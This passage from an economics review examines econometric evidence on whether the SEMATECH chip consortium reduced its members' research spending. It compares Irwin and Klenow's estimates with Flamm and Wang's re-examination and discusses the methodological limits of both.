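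To tell these cases apart, economists need data on members' production costs and technology as well as their budgets. Irwin and Klenow looked at profit and productivity for this reason, but profit alone is not enough, because firms that agree to do less research also become more profitable. If members cut spending and their productivity still grows as fast as it otherwise would have, that suggests they saved money by sharing work, while slower growth suggests a real loss of research.

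## The Irwin and Klenow study of members' spending

Irwin and Klenow estimated how SEMATECH affected its members' research spending by comparing them with chip makers that stayed outside, using company accounts from before and after the consortium began. They estimated that membership lowered research spending as a share of sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. From this they calculated that SEMATECH cut its members' research spending by about $300 million a year.

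### The firms and their raw averages

Irwin and Klenow took their data from Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts. They used every American firm in it whose main business was semiconductors and that reported its research spending. This gave them 71 firms and 689 firm-years (one firm's accounts for one year) between 1970 and 1993. The average firm appears in only about ten of the 24 years.

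Only six of SEMATECH's 14 members were in the sample: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. The other eight, including IBM, Motorola and Hewlett-Packard, made chips as one part of a larger business. LSI Logic and Micron left in January 1992, so they count as members for four years, 1988 to 1991. The other four firms in the sample count for six years. That makes 32 firm-years of membership, less than 5% of the sample.

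Average research intensity in the two groups changed as follows.

| | Before 1988 | From 1988 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.5% | 11.4% | +0.9 |
| Non-members | 7.4% | 11.3% | +3.9 |

Members' research intensity rose after they joined. Irwin and Klenow write that SEMATECH cut research spending, meaning that members would have spent more without it. If members would otherwise have matched the non-members' rise of 3.9 points, SEMATECH lowered their intensity by 3.0 points.

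Irwin and Klenow did not rely on this simple comparison because the non-members of the early 1990s were not the same firms as those of the 1970s. They suspected that firms founded in the mid-1980s did more research than the ones they replaced, which would have raised the non-members' average even if no firm had changed its behaviour.

### What the regression controls for

To deal with this, they estimated the following equation:

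Research intensity = J₁ × membership + J₂ × last year's research intensity + firm, year and age effects + error

Membership equals 1 in the years when a firm belonged to SEMATECH and 0 otherwise. J₁ is the immediate change in research intensity associated with membership, holding the other variables in the equation constant.

The firm effects give each company its own baseline, and only departures from that baseline count towards J₁. If Intel always spent a larger share of its sales on research than other firms did, that constant difference does not affect J₁. The firm effects also remove the problem of new firms with heavier research programmes. The year effects account for anything that affected the whole industry at once, such as the slump of 1985.

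Age matters because research takes time to produce sales, so a young firm can have a high research intensity just because its first products have barely reached customers. Irwin and Klenow group firms by age: up to two years, three to five, and six or more. In their results, however, research intensity rises with age. In the first regression, it is 3.5 points higher in the oldest group than in the youngest, other things equal.

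They included last year's intensity because a firm cannot easily hire or dismiss a large part of its research staff in a single year. J₁ therefore measures only the first-year effect of membership. In the first regression, J₁ is −1.30 and J₂ is 0.43. These estimates imply that membership lowers intensity by 1.30 points in the first year. In the second year, 43% of that fall carries over and adds to a new fall of 1.30, for a total of 1.86 points. The total eventually settles at 1.30/(1 − 0.43), or about 2.3 points. Flamm and Wang point out that the 1996 article gives only the immediate effect.

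### The estimates

Irwin and Klenow ran the regression over two periods. In each, they weighted firm-years equally and then by the firm's assets, so that large companies counted for more. They also repeated the regressions with research as a percentage of assets instead of sales. The table gives the estimated effect of membership in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| | 1970–93, equal weights | 1970–93, weighted by assets | 1980–93, equal weights | 1980–93, weighted by assets |
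|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research as % of sales | −1.30 (0.49) | −1.02 (0.33) | −1.83 (0.60) | −1.84 (0.49) |
| Research as % of assets | −1.04 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.45) | −1.51 (0.49) | −1.20 (0.36) |

A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to differ from the true value by chance. Economists usually call a result statistically significant if it is more than about two standard errors from zero, and all four estimates for sales meet this standard. They are still imprecise, however, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from a fall of 0.3 points to a fall of 2.3 points.

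Flamm and Wang, who later failed to reproduce many of the article's results, report that the headings for its sales and assets results were swapped. With the headings corrected, the estimates for sales would be −1.0 to −1.5. This correction alone would not change the conclusion much.

Irwin and Klenow report that the result held in several checks, though they do not print the figures. They dated the start of SEMATECH to 1987 and to 1989 instead of 1988, measured age in other ways, and used an earlier edition of Compustat that ended in 1992 and had a slightly different mix of firms. Probably the most useful check was leaving out Intel, because its success in microprocessors could have distorted an average over six companies.

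### Where the $300 million comes from

In 1991 the six members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion and spent $2.2 billion on research, or 10.6% of sales. Irwin and Klenow took 1.4 percentage points as a typical estimate of how much membership reduced that share. By that estimate, the six would have spent 12% of sales, or about $2.5 billion, without SEMATECH, roughly $300 million more than they did.

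All the firms in the sample together spent $3.2 billion on research and had sales of $31.1 billion. Adding back the $300 million raises their research intensity from 10.3% to 11.2%, so by this calculation SEMATECH reduced the industry's research spending by 9%.

The $300 million cut in research spending that the article's abstract attributes to SEMATECH's members covers only six of them. The sample contains no evidence on whether IBM, Motorola and the other six absent members also cut their spending. "The industry" in the 9% figure likewise means the firms in the sample.

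Irwin and Klenow acknowledge that the calculation also assumes SEMATECH did not change any firm's sales or non-members' research spending. They do not say whether they adjusted the 1991 sales figures for price changes. They did so when they measured productivity, and if they did so here too, the $300 million is not in 1991 dollars.

Irwin and Klenow's figure for the cut in members' research spending is less precise than it looks. Their four published estimates imply cuts ranging from about $210 million to $380 million, and the 95% range around the first estimate alone runs from $70 million to $470 million. They also used the immediate effect of membership to calculate the cut, although members had belonged for four years. If the effect builds up as their equation implies, the first regression gives a fall of 2.2 points by 1991, or about $455 million.

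### How useful the consortium's research must have been

In Irwin and Klenow's simple case, where 14 equal members each pay 1% of sales, their formula turns a fall of 1.4 points into a usefulness parameter (θ) of about 0.09. But the members in the sample averaged $3.45 billion in sales in 1991, and the rules capped dues at $15 million, or 0.43% of that. If 14 firms of this size had each paid 1%, their dues would have totaled $483 million, and the government's match would have doubled that to $966 million. SEMATECH's actual budget was about $200 million. The formula therefore spreads the members' savings over a budget nearly five times too large, and so understates how useful each dollar of its research was.

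For a firm with sales of $3.45 billion, a fall of 1.4 points in total research spending as a share of sales is $48 million. Total spending includes the firm's dues, which are capped at $15 million, so its in-house research must have fallen by $63 million. Dividing that by the consortium's actual budget of $200 million gives a θ of about 0.32. The lowest and highest published estimates of the fall give 0.25 and 0.39.

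A θ of 0.09 is easy to believe, but 0.32 is much harder, because it means that nearly a third of SEMATECH's work replaced research that the average member in the sample would otherwise have paid for itself. Irwin and Klenow say that contracts with equipment makers fit the commitment hypothesis better than the sharing hypothesis, and by 1991 these contracts took up $130 million of a $233 million budget. If the contracts replaced no in-house research, the remaining $103 million must have replaced $63 million of research at each firm, which is a θ of 0.6 for that part of the budget. The contracts probably saved members some work, because each no longer had to test every new machine by itself, but it is hard to see how they could have saved enough to make the 0.32 estimate easy to believe.

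Differences in size among the six firms could partly resolve this difficulty. The same dollar saving is a larger share of sales at a smaller firm, and the equally weighted regressions count a small firm's fall in R&D intensity as much as a large firm's. If three of the firms had sales of $6 billion each and the other three had $900 million each, a θ of 0.16 would lower intensity by 0.3 percentage points at the large firms and 2.6 at the small ones, for an average of about 1.4.

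But if θ were the same for every member, weighting the regression towards large companies should have made the estimated effect far smaller, about 0.6 points in this example. The published estimates fall only from 1.30 to 1.02 in the longer period and do not fall at all in the shorter one. Either SEMATECH's research was more useful to the large members, as Irwin and Klenow suggest it may have been, or something other than sharing lowered the large members' research intensity.

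The cap also undermines Irwin and Klenow's upper limit of 0.36 on θ. A company that spends 10% of its $3.45 billion in sales on research has a research budget of $345 million, which is more than SEMATECH's entire budget. It would therefore have kept its own laboratories open even if every consortium dollar had been worth a full dollar to it.

The cap on dues lowers the largest rise in research intensity that the commitment hypothesis can predict. A member that keeps its in-house research unchanged and pays its dues on top spends $15 million more, which is 0.43% of sales for the average firm in the sample, rather than the 1% that Irwin and Klenow allowed. The standard errors on their estimates run from 0.33 to 0.60 percentage points, so the regression could detect a large fall in spending but would probably not have produced a significant rise, even if every member had behaved exactly as the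 hypothesis predicts. The negative estimates do count against a rise of 0.43 points, if nothing else pushed members' research intensity down.

### Profit, investment and productivity

Irwin and Klenow ran similar regressions for profit and productivity, on slightly different samples of 75 to 80 firms. They measured profit as sales minus the cost of labour and materials, and productivity as sales per employee, adjusted for chip prices. The estimated effects of membership are again in percentage points.

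| | 1970–93, equal weights | 1970–93, weighted by assets | 1980–93, equal weights | 1980–93, weighted by assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit as % of sales | 6.28 (1.56) | 5.44 (1.38) | 6.71 (1.78) | 5.89 (1.53) |
| Profit as % of assets | 2.01 (1.66) | 3.63 (1.63) | 4.11 (1.90) | 4.66 (1.82) |
| Annual productivity growth | 5.8 (4.4) | 1.0 (3.6) | 4.9 (5.5) | −0.4 (3.9) |

Profit rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to sales and by 2 to 5 points relative to assets. Irwin and Klenow call this broadly consistent with the sharing hypothesis. But that hypothesis predicts a smaller rise, because pure sharing should raise profit only by the amount that research spending falls, which is about 1.4% of sales. The estimated rise relative to sales is around four times as large, and the bottom of its 95% range is at least 2.7 points in every regression.

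Something else must therefore have been helping members at the same time. Candidates include a weaker dollar, the trade agreement with Japan, and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors, all of which Irwin and Klenow cite in explaining why they would not credit SEMATECH with the industry's recovery. The year effects remove the effect of these factors on the industry as a whole, but not any extra benefit to members. This is a problem for the main result too, because whatever raised members' profits may also have raised their sales, and higher sales lower research intensity.

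Profit should rise at different times under the two hypotheses, but the estimates do not help distinguish between them, because moving the start of membership to any year from 1987 to 1990 made little difference to the results.

SEMATECH's turn towards equipment should have raised members' investment if it let them buy better machines before anyone else. Investment fell in both groups after 1988, from 17.1% to 15.6% of sales among members and from 10.0% to 7.3% among non-members. In the regressions, the estimated effect of membership was positive but not statistically significant.

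The productivity results are too imprecise to show whether members lost any useful research. Average productivity growth rose from 9.6% to 13.1% a year among members and slipped from 9.2% to 8.9% among non-members. But growth at individual firms varied so much from year to year that Irwin and Klenow describe their estimates as uninformative. Their first estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of 3 points a year to a gain of 14. They also had to use one price index for all chips, so a firm whose prices held up better than average would have looked more productive than it was.

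Irwin and Klenow view the fall in members' spending as efficient. That view depends on members' effective research staying the same, and the productivity figures are too noisy to confirm that it did.

### Other explanations for the fall

Firms chose whether to join SEMATECH, and their research plans may have influenced the choice. A company that had already decided in 1987 to hold down its research spending, for example, would have found cheap access to joint research appealing, but its spending would have fallen even if it had not joined. Firm effects do not solve this problem because they remove only the differences between companies that stay constant over time.

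Because firms chose whether to join SEMATECH, Irwin and Klenow tried to use an instrument, which is something that affects whether a firm joins but has no other connection with its research intensity. They chose size, measured by assets. Large firms had more to gain from joint research, and a cap kept their dues from rising in proportion to their size. Before 1988, size and research intensity were unrelated in the sample, as the method requires, but size predicted membership too weakly to be useful. Irwin and Klenow also considered diversification but could not find a good measure of it. The published estimates therefore assume that members and non-members would have changed in the same way without SEMATECH.

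Research intensity can also fall because sales rise. A firm with sales of $3.45 billion and a research intensity of 12% spends $414 million on research. If its sales grow by 13% and its research spending stays the same, its intensity drops to 10.6%. This drop is as large as the whole estimated effect, even though the firm has cancelled no projects.

Rising sales may explain part of the fall in members' research intensity. Micron and Texas Instruments both made memory chips, which had recovered from the severe slump of the mid-1980s by the time SEMATECH opened, and Intel gained from the shift towards microprocessors. Leaving out Intel, the most obvious case, did not change the result. Measuring research against assets also gave similar estimates. This is only partly reassuring, because although a boom usually takes longer to raise a company's assets than its sales, profitable firms build up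 assets too. If SEMATECH itself increased members' sales, their research intensity would have fallen because the consortium worked, and most of the estimated $300 million cut in research spending would not have happened.

The choice of non-members matters as much as the choice of members. Flamm and Wang classified the 71 firms and found that only 11, all six members and five non-members, manufactured a broad range of chips. Of the other 60, ten designed chips but did not manufacture them, and 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors. If research intensity was rising in these other lines of business for reasons unrelated to SEMATECH, members would appear to have cut back even if they had kept to their usual pattern of spending.

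SEMATECH may also have changed non-members' research spending. If non-members spent more to keep up with a subsidised rival, the gap between the groups would widen without any cut by members. If they relied on better equipment that SEMATECH had paid for and did less research themselves, the comparison would understate the members' cut. Irwin and Klenow stress that their method measures only the difference between the two groups, and the year effects absorb any change among non-members.

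The sample includes only six members, so the standard errors understate how much chance could have affected the result. Six years of accounts from National Semiconductor are not six independent observations, because a change of strategy in 1989 would affect every later year. Including the previous year's research intensity in the equation partly corrects for this, but a lasting change at two or three of the six companies could still produce much of the estimated effect. In a poll by Irwin and Klenow, three of the five members that responded reported no effect on their total research spending.

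### The case against the subsidy

Irwin and Klenow released the study as a working paper in 1994 and wrote in its abstract that they would "test" the commitment and sharing hypotheses. In the published version, they changed "test" to "examine" and conceded in the text that they had not explicitly tested either hypothesis. They concluded only that the results were more consistent with the sharing hypothesis than with the commitment hypothesis.

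*No Thanks For Sharing*, a Reason magazine article about the working paper, quotes Klenow as saying that SEMATECH "is not worth the government money put into it". The study does not establish this. Irwin and Klenow write in their conclusion that judging the subsidy would require much more detailed evidence on what chip buyers gained and on how the profits of firms inside and outside the consortium changed.

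Irwin and Klenow's earlier work gives the subsidy some support. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), they studied how makers of memory chips improve with experience, using data on seven generations of chips from 1974 to 1992. A firm learned three times as much from making an extra chip itself as it did when another firm made one. Knowledge also spread as easily between countries as within them, so some of the benefit of an American subsidy could go to foreign rivals.

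They returned to this finding in *Sematech: Purpose and Performance*, a shorter article published in November 1996, and accepted that such spillovers may justify government support for research on chip manufacturing. The finding also matters for their interpretation of the fall in members' spending. If research spread between firms as production experience did, the spillover rate β would be about one third, low enough for a research cartel to cut spending in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. The fall would then not be evidence against a joint commitment. But research differs from production experience, and spillovers were probably larger for SEMATECH's work on equipment.

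## The Flamm and Wang re-examination

Flamm and Wang obtained Irwin and Klenow's computer code and some of their data, and reran the regressions. Many of the new results differed from the published figures. Flamm and Wang then sorted the firms by type, corrected a known bias in the method, and added 46 firms and five more years of accounts. Most of their estimates still suggest that members spent less on research than they otherwise would have. But the size of the reduction depends heavily on how they set up the regression, and few of the estimates that correct for the bias differ clearly from zero.

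### Errors in the published figures

Flamm and Wang found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped the headings of their sales and assets results, and the averages in the 1996 article support this. Across the 689 firm-years from 1970 to 1993, research averaged just over 9.2% of sales and 9.8% of assets, but the table of results reverses these two averages. The averages for 1980 to 1993 are all 10.4, so they cannot confirm the swap for those years.

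Flamm and Wang tried to reproduce two regressions that estimate the effect of membership on research intensity from 1970 to 1993. With the headings corrected, the original estimates are −1.04 percentage points when every firm-year counts equally and −1.53 when firm-years are weighted by the firm's assets. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Published | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of membership, equal weights | −1.04 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.56) |
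| Effect of membership, weighted by assets | −1.53 (0.45) | −1.53 (0.52) |
| Last year's intensity, equal weights | 0.26 (0.06) | 0.26 (0.08) |
| Last year's intensity, weighted by assets | 0.36 (0.06) | 0.36 (0.07) |

Flamm and Wang re-ran the original regressions using the same data and a later version of the same software. They reproduced most of the coefficients but not most of the standard errors, which were generally a little larger in the re-run. The asset-weighted effect remains statistically significant, at nearly three standard errors from zero.

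The equally weighted effect almost disappears. Flamm and Wang give its unrounded value as −0.0104, which has the same digits as the published figure of −1.04, so somebody probably misplaced a factor of 100. They conclude that the published figure is 100 times too large. However, statistical software usually handles percentages as fractions (0.12 for 12%), and both pairs of economists multiplied their coefficients by 100 before printing them. If −0.0104 was the software's output as a fraction, Flamm and Wang are mistaken and the effect is −1.04 percentage points.

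The other results do not settle whether the correct estimate is −1.04 or −0.0104 percentage points. When Flamm and Wang dropped about a third of the firms, they got an equally weighted estimate of 0.07, close to −0.0104. But Irwin and Klenow's equally weighted estimate for 1980 to 1993, with the headings corrected, is −1.51, which is more consistent with −1.04. At the six members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, −1.04 points is a cut of about $215 million a year, and −0.0104 points is a cut of about $2 million.

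The two results are less contradictory than Flamm and Wang make them look. They stress that the equally weighted estimate, −0.01, is far outside the 95% confidence interval of the asset-weighted estimate. But the equally weighted estimate is itself uncertain, with an interval from about −1.1 to +1.1, and the two intervals overlap.

Irwin and Klenow do not appear to have replied. Their article's entry in EconPapers, a database of economics publications, links to the 1994 working paper but not to any correction.

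Flamm had presented an earlier version of the work at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*. He estimated then that the effect on members' research spending was approximately zero, but warned that his conclusion depended on how companies accounted for their SEMATECH dues. If they left dues out of research spending, a firm that moved money from its own laboratories to the consortium would seem to have cut its research. A SEMATECH official told Flamm and Wang in 2001 that members did count dues as research spending, so the figures measure total research spending, as both studies assumed.

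### The comparison group

Flamm and Wang looked at what each of the 71 firms in the original sample actually did.

| Type of firm | Number | SEMATECH members |
|---|---|---|
| Broad chip makers, with a wide range of products | 11 | 6 |
| Narrow chip makers, with a few specialised products | 27 | 0 |
| Firms that designed chips but did not manufacture them | 10 | 0 |
| Makers of simple devices, such as single transistors | 11 | 0 |
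| Others | 12 | 0 |

Two of the 12 others made materials, five made other electronic components, and five did something else. The 71 include Kyocera, a Japanese ceramics and electronics company. Flamm and Wang count 11 broad chip makers in their text but 12 in their tables, and do not explain the difference.

Including firms in other lines of business can distort the comparison. Suppose design-only firms raised their research intensity by 4 points in the early 1990s while manufacturers kept theirs constant. If design-only firms made up half of the comparison group, average intensity among non-members would rise by 2 points. Members would then appear to have cut their intensity by 2 points, even though it had not changed.

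Flamm and Wang therefore repeated the regressions with narrower comparison groups. The table gives the immediate effect of membership, in percentage points of sales. The standard errors for the three smaller groups are robust, which means they allow for some firms' figures varying more than others'.

| Firms in the regression | Equal weights | Weighted by assets |
|---|---|---|
| All 71 firms | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
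| Broad, narrow and design-only | 0.07 (0.66) | −1.21 (0.58) |
| Broad and narrow | −0.68 (0.62) | −1.52 (0.59) |
| Broad only | −0.21 (0.89) | −1.29 (0.90) |

The asset-weighted estimates barely change when design firms and transistor makers are removed, which gives some support to Irwin and Klenow's result. If a rise in research at those firms had produced it, the estimates should have shrunk. Comparing members only with other broad chip makers makes the estimate too imprecise to rule out zero, as expected with so few companies. None of the equally weighted estimates is much more than one standard error from zero.

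Flamm and Wang used Wald tests to decide which firms belonged in the comparison. These tests check whether two groups of firms are similar enough to share the same coefficients. Flamm and Wang found no reason to exclude the narrow chip makers, or to exclude the design-only firms from the asset-weighted regressions. They did reject the makers of simple devices and the suppliers of materials. Because the estimates are so imprecise, the tests would detect only large differences, so passing one is weak evidence that the groups are similar.

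### Why the largest firms drive the weighted results

In an asset-weighted regression, a firm-year with $5 billion in assets counts as much as a hundred firm-years with $50 million each. Economists often use such weights because small firms' research intensity is erratic, since one cancelled order can lower a small firm's sales enough to raise it by several points. But with these weights, the result mostly describes the largest members, Intel and Texas Instruments, and the much smaller LSI Logic and Micron hardly affect it.

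If the effect were the same at every member, both ways of weighting would give roughly the same answer. Flamm and Wang's results suggest instead that large members cut their research intensity and small ones did not. The sharing hypothesis predicts the opposite if SEMATECH's research was equally useful to all members.

SEMATECH's research may have been more useful to the largest members, but Intel's success in microprocessors could have produced the same pattern by raising its sales faster than its research spending. Irwin and Klenow's check without Intel does not settle this, because they did not say whether it covered the asset-weighted regressions, where Intel matters most.

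Large non-members have just as much influence in a weighted regression, and few non-members were large. In the original sample, Kyocera probably counted for more than dozens of small American chip makers combined. When Flamm and Wang added firms, they included Mitsubishi Electric, a Japanese conglomerate that also makes lifts and power equipment. Its research intensity depends on many businesses other than chips, yet it would be one of the main comparisons for Intel in a weighted regression.

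### The bias from last year's research intensity

Both studies control for the previous year's research intensity and give each firm its own baseline, in effect its average over the years in the sample. Doing both biases the estimates when there are only a few years of accounts.

A firm with five years of accounts might spend 10% of its sales on research every year except the third, when a one-off project raises the figure to 15%. Its average is 11%, so the third year is 4 points above average and the fourth is 1 point below. In the regression, high spending in one year then appears to lead to low spending in the next, even though the two are unrelated. With 24 years of accounts, the same project would raise the average only to 10.2%, and the fourth year would be just 0.2 points below it.

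The bias makes firms' research budgets appear less persistent than they are. The average firm in Irwin and Klenow's sample has only about ten years of accounts, so the bias is large enough to matter. It can push the estimate of membership's immediate effect up or down, and it distorts the estimate of the long-run effect even more.

Flamm and Wang calculated both the immediate effect and the long-run effect, which includes what carries over from earlier years. Their asset-weighted regressions on the original data put the long-run fall at 1.9 to 2.3 points, depending on the comparison group. With a carry-over of about 0.35, about 95% of this fall would have happened within three years, so the long-run figure is the better guide to members' spending by 1991. On the six members' sales that year, a fall of 2 points is more than $400 million. But if the bias made the estimated carry-over too low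 and the true figure was 0.6, an immediate fall of 1.5 points would grow to 3.8 in the long run, compared with 2.3 at a carry-over of 0.35.

To remove the bias, Flamm and Wang used each firm's change from one year to the next instead of comparing the firm with its average. A firm's baseline is the same in both years, so it drops out. This creates a new problem, because an unusually high research budget last year raises last year's change and lowers this year's. Flamm and Wang therefore used instruments that help predict last year's change but should be unrelated to recent surprises in the firm's research. These were research intensity two years earlier and the firm's assets in the current year and the two before.

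Current assets are a questionable choice because an unexpectedly good year raises a firm's sales, which lowers its research intensity, and may also raise its assets. The method's larger drawback is lost precision, because only the years in which a firm joined or left now contribute directly to the estimate. Six firms in the original sample joined in 1988 and two of them had left by 1992, which makes eight changes in all.

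The results for the original data, again with robust standard errors, are as follows.

| Corrected for the bias | Immediate effect, equal weights | Immediate effect, weighted by assets | Long-run effect, weighted by assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and narrow chip makers | −0.73 (1.04) | 0.05 (1.09) | 0.19 (4.64) |
| Broad chip makers only | −1.34 (1.21) | −1.16 (1.11) | −3.99 (6.25) |

None of these estimates is clearly different from zero. For broad and narrow chip makers, the correction moves the asset-weighted estimate from −1.52 to 0.05. The 95% interval around 0.05 runs from −2.1 to 2.2 and still contains the earlier figure, so the correction does not show that the fall was an illusion. The long-run estimates are even less precise. Among broad chip makers, the interval runs from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 8, which is very wide given that members spent only about 11% of their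 sales on research in total.

### Five more years and 46 more firms

Flamm and Wang extended the accounts from 1993 to 1998, which nearly doubled the number of years in the data in which SEMATECH had members. They also added three broad chip makers (one of which later joined SEMATECH), 15 narrow ones, 19 design-only firms and nine others. They hoped this would make the estimates more precise.

| Firms in the regression, to 1998 | Immediate effect, equal weights | Immediate effect, weighted by assets | Long-run effect, weighted by assets | Immediate effect, weighted and corrected for the bias |
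|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad only | 1.24 (0.77) | −2.28 (1.13) | −8.74 (4.92) | −1.13 (0.58) |
| Broad and narrow | −3.96 (3.04) | −2.25 (0.98) | −4.58 (1.93) | −0.71 (0.73) |
| Broad, narrow and design-only | −6.53 (3.65) | −3.70 (1.24) | −4.00 (1.29) | −1.02 (0.63) |

Instead, the standard errors grew, rising from 0.62 to 3.04 for broad and narrow chip makers with equal weights. The estimated falls with asset weights became larger but less believable. If SEMATECH had lowered members' research intensity by 8.7 points in the long run, members would have spent almost 20% of their sales on research without it. For broad chip makers, the estimated effect changes from a rise of 1.2 points when all firms count equally to a fall of 2.3 points when large firms count for more.

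Flamm and Wang took the larger standard errors as a hint that SEMATECH's effect had changed over time. The new firms in the extended data may be a simpler explanation. In the original data, the equally weighted regression for broad and narrow chip makers typically missed a firm's research intensity by about 3 percentage points. In the extended data it missed by 24 points, and by 41 once design-only firms were included. Errors that large probably come from young companies with hardly any sales. A start-up that sells $1 million of chips and spends $3 million on research has a research intensity of 300%, and a handful of such firms can outweigh the rest of the sample.

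Flamm and Wang next let the effect vary by period, since SEMATECH had started slowly and then changed its purpose. They used statistical tests to find groups of years in which the effect seemed stable. These are the asset-weighted results.

| | 1988 | 1989–92 | 1993–97 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and narrow | −2.08 (1.16) | −2.29 (1.12) | −1.57 (1.05) | −5.51 (1.86) |
| Broad, narrow and design-only | −2.13 (1.36) | −4.75 (1.76) | −3.04 (1.29) | −6.28 (2.92) |
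| Broad and narrow, corrected for the bias | −0.46 (0.96) | −1.40 (0.85) | −0.97 (0.91) | −5.10 (1.73) |

The estimates for 1989 to 1992 fit the sharing hypothesis best, because SEMATECH was by then producing results that members could use. They are statistically significant only without the correction. The 1988 estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence, but without the correction it is about as large as the next estimate for broad and narrow chip makers, which is odd because the consortium had little research to share that year.

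The largest estimated fall is in 1998. Flamm and Wang write that none of their bias-corrected effects is significant, but in their own table this estimate is about three standard errors from zero. Research as a share of sales jumped across the chip industry that year, but rose less among members. Flamm and Wang speculate that joint research between 1993 and 1997 had put members ahead, so other firms had to spend heavily to catch up. They also suggest that foreign companies had brought new money into the consortium, which let the American members limit their own spending.

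Neither explanation easily accounts for a fall of 5.5 percentage points. The six members averaged $3.45 billion in sales in 1991, and for a firm of that size the fall would amount to $190 million a year. That is nearly as much as SEMATECH's whole budget when the government was paying half. Sharing could save a member that much only if almost every dollar the consortium spent replaced a dollar of that member's own research. Federal funding had also ended by 1998, so any saving from the subsidy should have shrunk. More likely, sales held up better at large members than at other firms that year, which would produce the same gap without any saving on research.

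### Equipment suppliers

SEMATECH might also have changed research spending at the companies that supplied its members. In 1987 American makers of chip equipment and materials formed SEMI/SEMATECH to work with the consortium. It had a seat on SEMATECH's board and organised the joint development projects. Equipment makers were receiving more than half of SEMATECH's budget by 1991, so an effect on research spending ought to be easier to find among them than among chip makers.

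Flamm and Wang list 65 equipment companies, fewer than half of which took part in SEMI/SEMATECH, and compare participants with non-participants in the same way. They estimate that participation raised research intensity by 0.44 points with equal weights (standard error 1.08) and by 1.07 points with asset weights (1.16). After the correction for bias, the estimates are 0.10 (3.36) and −2.17 (3.64), which are consistent with a sizeable rise, a sizeable fall or no change. Flamm had reported a possible slight fall in his symposium talk.

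The comparison was difficult. Most of the companies came from an official industry category that covers many kinds of specialised machinery, and the non-participants include Hi-Rise Recycling Systems. Suppliers' research intensity also varied far more than chip makers', so even an effect of 2 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Six members and the limits of standard errors

The sample has only six members, and adding more non-members cannot make up for that. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) warn in *Inference with few treated units* that the usual standard errors may be unreliable when only a few units are "treated", meaning subject to the policy being studied, even if the total sample is large. The usual formulas rely on chance differences averaging out over many treated units, and those differences may not average out over six. If Intel and Texas Instruments both happened to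 have strong sales after 1988, the other 65 firms' accounts would not cancel that out.

As a rough guide, if the six members provide only six independent pieces of evidence, an estimate has to be about 2.6 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of the usual 2. By that standard, the asset-weighted estimate for all 71 firms (−1.53) is still significant, the one for broad and narrow chip makers (−1.52) is borderline, and the one that includes design-only firms (−1.21) is not significant. The standard errors are probably too small, which would make even this test too lenient.

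One alternative that Alvarez and colleagues survey is randomisation inference. Applied to SEMATECH, it would mean rerunning the regression many times, each time pretending that a different set of six firms had joined. If only a few of these imaginary consortia showed an effect as large as the real one, chance would be an unlikely explanation. There are 924 ways to pick six firms from 12 broad chip makers, which is enough for a test. But the simple form of the test works only if non-members' research intensity is about as erratic as members'. Small chip makers' intensity is more erratic than Intel's, so a test that included them would need to adjust for size.

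Economists could also use the synthetic control method. For each member, they would look for a weighted average of non-members whose research intensity had closely followed the member's before 1988, then see whether the two diverged afterwards. This needs long records from comparable firms. The members in Irwin and Klenow's sample have about 17 years of accounts each, but the non-members have only nine on average, and few resembled Intel or Texas Instruments.

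Shocks that hit several members at once are a further problem. Micron and Texas Instruments both sold memory chips, so a rise in memory prices would have lowered the research intensity of both. Alvarez and Ferman show in *Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Units and Spatial Correlation* (2020) that some methods designed for few treated units still work when only one unit is treated, but may fail when there are more. They offer alternatives that do not require economists to know which firms' shocks are correlated. Weaker assumptions generally widen confidence intervals, and the intervals for SEMATECH were already wide.

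### Flamm and Wang's verdict

Flamm and Wang conclude that SEMATECH seems to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat, to the extent that the regressions are credible. They do not say by how much. They mainly doubt the model, which assumes that each firm's research intensity stays a fixed distance from an industry-wide level that shifts from year to year. Chip companies did not behave that way, and the estimates changed whenever Flamm and Wang used different firms, years or weights.

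The most stable result in either study is the fall of 1.2 to 1.5 points in the original data when firms are weighted by assets. This makes it reasonable to think that the largest members' research intensity fell relative to other firms'. The evidence that SEMATECH caused this is weaker, and there is hardly any evidence of a fall at the smaller members.

Even with a reliable estimate of the fall in members' research spending, Flamm and Wang would not have known what kind of research SEMATECH did or whether it deserved public money. They are certain only that many members found SEMATECH worth its price, because those members kept paying for it after the subsidy ended.

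## Surveys, rates of return and stock prices

Several researchers and auditors studied SEMATECH without relying on company accounts. They asked members about their budgets and benefits, estimated what finished projects were worth, or examined how share prices reacted to SEMATECH's results. Most of this work measures whether members got good value for their dues, not whether they spent less on research. Suppose a member pays $10 million in dues and gains $20 million. Its total research spending, including dues, falls by $10 million if the gain came from cancelling $20 million of its own research, but rises by $10 million if the gain came from making chips more cheaply.

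### What members said about their research budgets

Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 current and former members whether SEMATECH had raised, lowered or not affected their total research spending, including dues. Of the five that replied, three reported no effect, meaning they had paid their dues out of an unchanged research budget. The other two said SEMATECH had made their research more efficient, so they could spend less.

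No member reported the rise that the commitment hypothesis predicts. But the three that reported no effect don't fit the regression estimates well either. A firm that paid the maximum dues of $15 million and kept its total research spending constant must have cut its own research by $15 million, or 7.5% of SEMATECH's $200 million budget. That gives a usefulness parameter (θ) of 0.075, while the average member in Irwin and Klenow's sample would have needed about 0.32 to produce the estimated fall. Irwin and Klenow warn that the firms that answered may not be typical, and answers from the other nine could easily reverse the result.

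A firm can also change the kind of research it pays for without changing its total spending. For example, a company that moves $15 million from designing its own products to improving machines that everybody can buy has committed that money to research with high spillovers.

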